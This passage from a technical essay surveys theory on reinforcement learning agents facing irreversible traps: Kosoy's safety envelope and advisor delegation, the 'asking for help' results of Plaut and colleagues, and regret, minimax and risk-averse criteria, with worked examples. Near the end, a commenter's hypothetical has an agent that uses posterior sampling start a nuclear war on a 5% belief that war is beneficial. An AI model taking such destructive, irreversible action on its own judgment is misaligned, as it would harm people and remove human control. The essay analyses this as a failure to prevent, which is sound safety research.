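Kosoy has also proposed a way for an agent to learn about traps without an advisor, which she calls the "expanding safety envelope". Each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe in each state if the hypothesis is true. The list need not be complete, but in every state it must include an action that is optimal in the long run. The agent begins by choosing at random among actions listed as safe under every hypothesis. It eventually settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting, and it learns how these actions work there. This rules out some hypotheses, so more actions may be listed as safe under all the remaining ones. The agent adds these actions to its choices and repeats the process.

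In the earlier example with a safe test, the agent starts with only the test and adds a or b once it knows which is safe. Without the test, no action is on both lists, so the procedure fails at the first step. Delegating to an advisor lets the agent learn even then, because the actions that a sane advisor might take under a hypothesis meet both requirements for a list.

Kosoy argues that the success of this procedure is easy to check, unlike learnability in general. For each hypothesis, the number of sets in which the agent can settle is at most the number of states, so there are few cases to check.

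Kosoy leaves open what regret bounds hold when the procedure succeeds. When it fails, one might look for the most probable set of hypotheses on which it would succeed, though she suspects this can only be done approximately. If an agent relied on such a set and was wrong, it could fall into a trap, and it should then at least try to avoid others.

Kosoy also suggests treating very damaging but reversible mistakes as "quasi-traps". Standard regret bounds depend on the worst mistake an agent could make and recover from, even if a sensible agent would never make it. A cautious procedure that avoided such mistakes might have much better bounds. The agent would be optimistic where finding out that it is wrong would lose little reward, and pessimistic where finding out would lose a lot.

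### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's agent decides when to delegate by comparing hypotheses about the whole environment. The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies on similarity between situations instead. In each of T rounds, it sees an input described by n numbers and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the agent never observes this probability. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities for the actions taken in all T rounds, and its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

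The main assumption, "local generalization", is that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the two situations. A mistake in a familiar situation therefore carries only a small risk.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs between 0 and 1 into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and L = 1. A wrong action then has an average risk of 0.000025. If the agent asks about few of the sections and guesses in the rest, it makes about 500,000 mistakes and survives with a probability of about four in a million. In general, if the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks goes to zero, worst-case regret approaches 1.

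The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that an agent could learn in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic. Regret and the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks a question then go to zero as the number of rounds T grows. For n = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is of order T^(−1/3) with T^(5/6) questions, or about 0.01 with 100,000 questions over a million rounds.

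That paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when its actions change later states irreversibly. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that it can, even with infinitely many states and no resets. They measure regret by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so an agent that enters a trap the mentor avoids has high regret.

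Their agent learns to predict the mentor's action and asks the mentor at random times to improve its predictions. It follows a prediction only if the mentor took the predicted action in a state close enough to the current one, and otherwise asks. For n = 1 and 100 million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms, it asks roughly a million questions and makes about 100 mistakes. Each mistake raises the probability of reaching states the mentor would have avoided by at most 0.0001, so together they raise it by at most about 0.01. Even if the agent received no reward after reaching such a state, it would lose only about 1% of the total on average.

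| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States | Finitely many | Infinitely many, with distances between them |
| Benchmark | The optimal policy | The mentor's policy |
| Helper | Never destroys long-run value, sometimes acts optimally | Follows any fixed policy from a known learnable class |
| Agent's prior knowledge | A finite list of hypotheses | The class of mentor policies |
| Limit | γ approaches one | The number of steps T grows |
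| Order of average regret | (1−γ)^(1/4) | T^(−1/(2n+2)) |

The benchmarks can give very different results. If a mentor always presses the worse lever, a bird that copies it gets 0.5 seeds per press and has zero regret by the standard of Plaut and colleagues. Kosoy's theorem excludes this mentor because the mentor never takes the optimal action. The 2025 result also allows a mentor who sometimes takes fatal actions, but low regret then means only that the agent does nearly as well as an unsafe mentor.

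Plaut and colleagues state that Kosoy's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states. That number does not appear in her formula, although t̄ may depend on it. The formula includes the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, and a realistic environment might require very many hypotheses. The newer result does not need a list of hypotheses, but its rate depends heavily on the dimension n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an average regret of 0.01 takes 10⁸ steps for n = 1, 10¹² for n = 2 and 10⁴⁴ for n = 10.

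The agent must also be able to measure how similar two states are in risk. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot look almost the same on an X-ray, but if the danger rises sharply above 3 mm, the measure must treat them as very different. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, which they call a major open problem.

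## Criteria for priors whose regret cannot vanish

If an agent has no advisor and no safe way to test a dangerous action, there may be no policy whose Bayesian regret vanishes under its prior. Its designer still has to choose a policy, and reasonable criteria can lead to different choices even when there are only two actions.

Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 1 per step forever in the good environment, which has prior probability 0.95. In the fatal environment, which has prior probability 0.05, the same action immediately destroys the agent. A safe action gives a reward of 0.9 per step in both environments and does not reveal which one the agent is in.

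| Policy | Regret in the good environment | Regret in the fatal environment | Bayesian regret | Average value in the worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action | 0 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| Safe action | 0.1 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.9 |
| Risky with probability 0.1, otherwise safe | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.855 |

The Bayes-optimal policy takes the risky action. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret takes it with probability 0.1, and a designer who looks only at the worst 10% of runs prefers the safe action. None of these results depends on γ, so the three criteria still select different policies when the horizon is longer.

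### Bayes-optimality

A Bayes-optimal policy exists even when the prior contains traps, so one can judge an agent by how far its Bayesian regret exceeds the lowest attainable value. In the example, this excess is 0 for the risky action and 0.05 for the safe one. Kosoy has called approximating Bayes-optimality the "only obvious natural requirement" for agents that face traps.

She also says that finding a Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses. In her post *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, she asks what complexity theorists know about such problems in deterministic and stochastic environments.

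The satisfiability example from the section on learnability confirms her claim for deterministic environments. Each clause defined an environment, and the agent had to set all the variables without knowing which clause applied. If all clauses are equally likely, Bayesian regret at long horizons is close to the fraction of clauses that the agent's assignment does not satisfy. A Bayes-optimal agent must therefore satisfy as many clauses as possible, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

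Even a rough approximation can be hard. If every clause contains three different variables, a random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, which gives a Bayesian regret of about 0.125. Johan Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001) that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed improvement on 7/8, even when some assignment satisfies every clause. Such an algorithm therefore cannot guarantee a Bayesian regret much below 0.125 under every prior of this kind, including priors for which regret close to zero is attainable. Particular priors may still be easy, and Kosoy regards finding natural approximations that an agent can compute as the central question.

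Bayes-optimality also depends heavily on the prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider priors that give every computable environment a positive probability. For any computable deterministic policy and any ε > 0, they construct such a prior under which a Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy as long as the policy's expected value stays above ε.

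Suppose a prior gives probability 0.04 to an ordinary environment and 0.96 to a punishing one. In the ordinary environment, a lazy policy earns 0.05 per step and a better one earns 1. The punishing environment is identical as long as the agent follows the lazy policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after any departure. Both environments produce the same observations while the agent stays lazy, so its beliefs never change. Staying lazy is worth 0.05 and departing is worth at most 0.04, so the Bayes-optimal agent stays lazy forever. Its regret in the ordinary environment is 0.95, but its Bayesian regret is only 0.038.

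Kosoy calls this problem "Bayesian paranoia". Her example is an agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, so it never lifts the arm and never learns otherwise. Giving every environment some weight does not prevent such behaviour. AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter's bad priors correspond to unusual choices of language.

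Pareto optimality doesn't require a prior, but it can be too weak to rule out any policy. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this standard in the class of all computable environments. In the risky-or-safe example, raising the probability of the risky action always helps in the good environment and hurts in the fatal one, so all three policies in the table are Pareto-optimal.

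### Worst-case regret and the least favourable prior

Minimising worst-case regret requires a class of environments but no prior. A classical theorem nevertheless connects it to Bayesian regret. For a finite class, and if policies may randomise,

min over π of max over μ of Reg(π, μ) = max over ζ of min over π of BR(π, ζ),

where BR(π, ζ) is the Bayesian regret of π under the prior ζ. The left-hand side is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can guarantee. The right-hand side is the lowest Bayesian regret attainable under the least favourable prior, the one that makes this minimum as large as possible.

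Half of the theorem holds because an average never exceeds a maximum. Under any prior, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret has a Bayesian regret no higher than its worst-case regret, so the right-hand side cannot exceed the left. The other half comes from a game in which a designer picks a policy, an opponent picks an environment, and the designer's loss is the regret. A prior is a randomised choice of environment, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that when both sides can randomise, neither gains from seeing the other's strategy first.

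In the example, let p be the probability of the fatal environment. The risky action has Bayesian regret 0.9p and the safe one 0.1(1−p). The smaller of the two is largest at p = 0.1, where both equal 0.09. This equals the lowest worst-case regret, as the theorem implies.

Under the least favourable prior, every mixture of the two actions has a Bayesian regret of 0.09. Always taking the risky action is therefore also Bayes-optimal, although its worst-case regret is 0.9. A designer who knows the least favourable prior must still pick the cautious policy from among those that tie.

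An agent can get the same regrets without randomising. At γ = 0.9999, it can take the safe action for 23,025 steps and then switch to the risky one. The rewards after the switch have a total weight of 0.1, so its regret is again 0.09 in both environments. Its worst-case regret is therefore the same as that of the agent that randomises at the start, even though in the fatal environment it is certain to destroy itself, while the randomising agent survives with probability 0.9.

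The theorem also explains why Bayesian regret can vanish under a fixed prior while worst-case regret does not: the least favourable prior may change with γ. In the earlier example with two doors, the warning could come at any step. For every γ, there is a prior that puts the warning far beyond the effective horizon, which leaves Bayesian regret near one half. But no single prior can keep the warning beyond the horizon as the horizon grows.

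Worst-case regret helps with paranoia. In the lazy-policy example, the strategy that minimizes worst-case regret departs from that policy with probability 0.95 and has a regret of 0.0475 in both environments. The punishing environment has little influence because even a perfect agent earns only 0.05 per step there, so a mistake loses little.

Because regret depends on what a perfect agent could earn, adding an action can change which choice minimizes worst-case regret, even if the agent never uses the new action. Suppose the agent choosing between the risky and safe actions gets a third, which pays 1 per step in the fatal environment and 0 in the good one. The safe action now has a regret of 0.1 in both environments, and no mixture has a lower worst-case regret. An agent that minimizes worst-case regret would have taken the risky action with probability 0.1 before, but now always takes the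 safe one. Herman Chernoff raised this objection to minimax regret in 1954. The Bayes-optimal choice stays the same, because the new action has an expected value of only 0.05.

### Regret over a set of priors

A designer may trust a range of probabilities more than any single number. Pathak, commenting on a series of posts about infra-Bayesianism, proposed a criterion for this situation. It uses a credal set C, a set of priors that the designer considers reasonable, and takes the highest Bayesian regret over the set:

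max over ζ in C of BR(π, ζ).

If C contains only one prior, this is Bayesian regret. If C contains every prior on the class, it is worst-case regret, because one of those priors puts all its weight on the environment where the policy does worst.

The table applies the criterion to three ranges for the probability of the fatal environment. The last column shows a different rule, which maximises the lowest expected value over the same range.

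| Probability of the fatal environment | Lowest value of the highest Bayesian regret | Highest value of the lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 8% | 0.072, by taking the risky action | 0.92, by taking the risky action |
| 2% to 20% | 0.09, by taking the risky action with probability 0.1 | 0.9, by taking the safe action |
| 12% to 30% | 0.088, by taking the safe action | 0.9, by taking the safe action |

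When every prior in the set favours the same action, minimising the highest regret and maximising the lowest expected value both lead to that action. The second range includes priors on both sides of the 10% threshold, and the least favourable prior is among them, so minimising the highest regret gives the same policy as having no information about the probability. Maximising the lowest expected value means acting on the most pessimistic probability in the range, which is 20%.

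The second rule is closer to infra-Bayesianism. Pathak had expected credal sets to enter the theory through his definition of regret, and he wondered whether Kosoy meant this by "infra-Bayes-regret". In infra-Bayesianism, a policy is judged by its value in the worst environment that a law permits, and its regret is how far this value falls below the highest value that any policy can guarantee under the same law.

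The difference is large in the example. Suppose a single law permits both the good and the fatal environment. No policy can guarantee more than 0.9, so the safe action has zero regret and the risky action has regret 0.9. If the a-safe and b-safe environments form one law, an agent that picks its first action with a fair coin toss also has zero regret, because no policy can guarantee a higher value. It still ends up in the trap with probability 1/2. As in the earlier hidden-coin example, regret vanishes because the benchmark is lower, and the agent is no safer.

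Laws make it easier to cover the true environment. For example, one lever might release a seed with a probability that may change unpredictably between 0.4 and 0.8 from press to press, while another always releases a seed with probability 0.5. An agent only has to learn that the first lever guarantees 0.4 seeds per press on average and the second 0.5; it doesn't have to predict how the first lever will behave.

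Kosoy's master's thesis proves regret bounds for a family of such problems that generalises linear bandits, where expected reward is a linear function of the agent's choice. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Alexander Appel and Kosoy, extends this to a general framework where each decision comes with a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. Its upper and lower bounds don't match, but together determine which classes allow total regret to grow like a power of the number of rounds with an exponent below one.

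*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies learners that can predict several labels at once. A prediction counts as correct if one of the labels is right and the true hypothesis permits all of them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the lowest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over N rounds is constant, of order √N or of order N, depending on the class of hypotheses.

These results show that agents can learn both laws and complete environments. They don't solve the problem of traps, because they concern repeated rounds in which an earlier decision does not reduce what the agent can guarantee later. Covering agents that can destroy themselves in the first round requires a different kind of theorem.

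### The worst outcomes

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, keep the prior but maximise the average total reward over only the worst fraction α of runs. This average is called the conditional value at risk. With α = 0.1, half of these worst runs under the risky action end in destruction and the other half earn 1 per step, which gives the average of 0.5 in the first table.

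The criterion treats uncertainty about which environment the agent is in the same way as chance events within an environment. If a hidden coin flip within a single environment made the risky action fatal with the same probability of 0.05, the tail average would still be 0.5, but the action's Bayesian regret would fall from 0.045 to zero.

Rigter and colleagues find a policy by turning the problem into a game against an adversary. The adversary can change the probabilities of events, but it cannot make any complete run more than 1/α times as likely as before. At α = 0.1, it can raise the probability of the fatal environment from 0.05 to 0.5, which lowers the expected value of the risky action to 0.5. The tail average is therefore the lowest expected value over a credal set, which here contains every prior that gives the fatal environment a probability of at most 0.5.

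Solving this game exactly is practical only for small problems, so Rigter and colleagues use an approximate method that simulates possible futures. In tests on a betting game and a car navigation task, it did better in the worst runs than the methods they compared it with.

The fraction α determines how cautious the agent is. In the example, an agent refuses the risky action if the probability of the fatal environment exceeds α/10. At α = 0.1 the threshold is 1%, compared with 10% for an agent that maximises expected value. An agent with α = 0.1 would still accept a 0.5% chance of destruction for an extra 0.1 reward per step. A designer who finds this unacceptable can reduce α or change the rewards to reflect the harm.

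With a tail average, the ranking of policies can depend on whether they are compared by value or by regret. With the average over all runs, the policy with the lowest regret always has the highest value. At α = 0.47, the risky action has a tail value of about 0.894, slightly worse than the safe action's 0.9, but its regret in the worst 47% of runs averages about 0.096, slightly better than the safe action's 0.1. The rankings differ because the best attainable value is lower in the fatal environment than in the good one.

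A tail average can also leave most of an agent's behaviour undetermined. Suppose an unavoidable accident destroys the agent in 10% of runs before it makes any choice. With α = 0.1, the tail average is then zero whatever the agent does in the other 90%, even if it deliberately destroys itself in all of them. To avoid this, *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing the policy with the best expected value among those with the best tail average. In this example, the surviving agents would take the risky action, and 14.5% of all runs would end in destruction.

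Researchers later also found a flaw in a popular method for computing tail averages. The method solves the problem one step at a time while tracking how much of the tail remains, and it approximates the possible tail fractions with a grid. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this method can return a suboptimal policy no matter how fine the grid is. A designer who relies on the criterion therefore has to check the algorithm as well as the prior.

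Tail averages don't make the lazy agent less paranoid. Departing from the lazy policy leads to zero reward with probability 0.96, so a criterion that gives more weight to bad runs favours the lazy policy even more. The same is true of maximising the lowest expected value.

### Should regret have to vanish?

Kosoy claims that any reasonable learning algorithm has vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior. If she is right, these criteria are secondary. For deep neural networks, she cites work by Allen-Zhu and colleagues as a possible lead. They show that a three-layer network can learn anything that a similar network with sufficiently smooth activation functions can express. Their result concerns learning from existing data, where no prediction has irreversible effects, so it doesn't support her claim for problems with traps.

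The main objection appears in the comments on Kosoy's 2018 agenda. Kosoy describes a panel with two buttons, one leading to Heaven and the other to Hell. Anyone who presses neither within a minute goes to Hell, and the only way to find out which button is which is to press one. No learnable class contains both versions of the panel, so she asks what assumption would rule out one of them. A commenter answers that a theory should keep both versions and give up the guarantee in the limit, and that an agent should instead maximise expected utility under a fixed prior, as AIXI does. The commenter thinks asymptotic guarantees can apply to bounded optimisation problems but not to steering a civilisation, where some choices come only once.

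*Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* is a forum post about Cohen and colleagues' theorem on the dangers of exploration. Their paper concludes that artificial agents may need something like parenting. A reader of the post similarly asked why the paper did not recommend Bayes-optimality instead. Kosoy's criterion avoids part of this problem, since regret in the discount limit counts the reward an agent loses by destroying itself. But it gives no guidance on the two buttons, because no policy satisfies it.

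Kosoy concedes that one could replace regret bounds with the requirement that an agent approach Bayes-optimality as γ approaches one. Regret bounds would then be used to show that an AI system had acquired human knowledge and values, not to define intelligence. One of her two main reasons for resisting this is computational. Posterior sampling approaches Bayes-optimality efficiently when there are no traps, but she knows of no efficient method for priors in general. The hardness results support her on this point, but they show only that learnable classes are convenient and give no reason to think that the actual world belongs to one.

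Her other reason is that good performance in our universe should not be a coincidence. The commenter replies that evolution tries many simple priors, so it is no coincidence that an evolved animal has a good one. But they grant that the existence of a simple prior that works well in our universe still needs explaining, and that Bayesianism alone cannot prove that one exists. Why one exists is a fair question about the universe, but an engineer who already has good reasons for a prior can use it without knowing the answer.

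Kosoy also suggests that rationality includes a degree of optimism. Early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions did not know enough physics to be sure they would not destroy the world, yet they had few other ways to make progress. She speculates that humanity has mostly avoided traps because its environment is favourable. It is hard for a small group to destroy everyone, and in billions of years evolution has produced no gene sequence that wiped out all life.

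The commenter objects that most species have gone extinct, that avoiding nuclear war takes continual thought, and that people had to understand atmospheric chemistry before they could stop CFCs from destroying the ozone layer. Kosoy answers that a small group could not easily have destroyed humanity with CFCs and that governments acted only after some damage was apparent, so CFCs differ from a danger that people must handle correctly the first time.

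Past survival is weaker evidence than Kosoy's examples suggest, because if life had ended, nobody would be left to record it. Her answer about CFCs also supports the opposing view. If people avoided that danger partly because they saw early damage, the example is weak evidence about dangers that give no warning.

In reply, Kosoy proposes a more precise assumption, that the world has layers, each of which an agent can explore safely using what it learned in the previous ones. The agent would then learn how to avoid a trap before reaching it. Her example is nuclear war, which people already know enough to avoid without trying it. But she admits that this assumption may be little more than assuming that the prior is learnable. The commenter finds the approach interesting, but doubts that our world meets the condition and would not consider an algorithm safe if it worked only in such worlds.

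The commenter then asks what happens if an agent assigns 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. An agent using posterior sampling would have a 5% chance of starting a war at each draw, and after 14 draws the chance of war would exceed one half. Kosoy replies that the agent would presumably discard this hypothesis first, because the agent's initial policy would perform much worse under this hypothesis than under the more likely alternative. She offers this as an idea to formalise and does not prove it.

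Her 2019 algorithm is a better answer, but it needs an advisor. Suppose the agent discards hypotheses whose probability is below (1−γ)^(1/4). At an effective horizon of 10,000 steps, this threshold is 10%, so the agent ignores a hypothesis with 5% probability and is safe only because that hypothesis is false. At 100 million steps, the threshold is 1%, so the agent keeps the hypothesis. It then delegates, since under the other hypothesis the advisor would never start a war.

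The commenter is right about choices that an agent must make once and cannot investigate first. In the risky-or-safe example, the lowest attainable Bayesian regret is 0.045 at every γ. No policy can make it vanish, so the designer needs another criterion. Maximising expected utility gives an answer, but the answer depends on the prior. If the fatal probability were 0.15 instead of 0.05, the safe action would be better.

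Kosoy's criterion is more useful before the choice, because regret that cannot vanish is a sign that the agent needs another source of information. Suppose a reliable test reveals whether the risky action is fatal, but takes 400 steps during which the agent earns nothing. At γ = 0.9999, testing and then taking the better action has an expected value of about 0.956, compared with 0.95 for taking the risk immediately. Testing also lowers worst-case regret from 0.09 to about 0.04, and its average value in the worst 10% of runs is about 0.913, compared with 0.9 for the safe action. Designers who disagree about the risky action can therefore agree to run the test.
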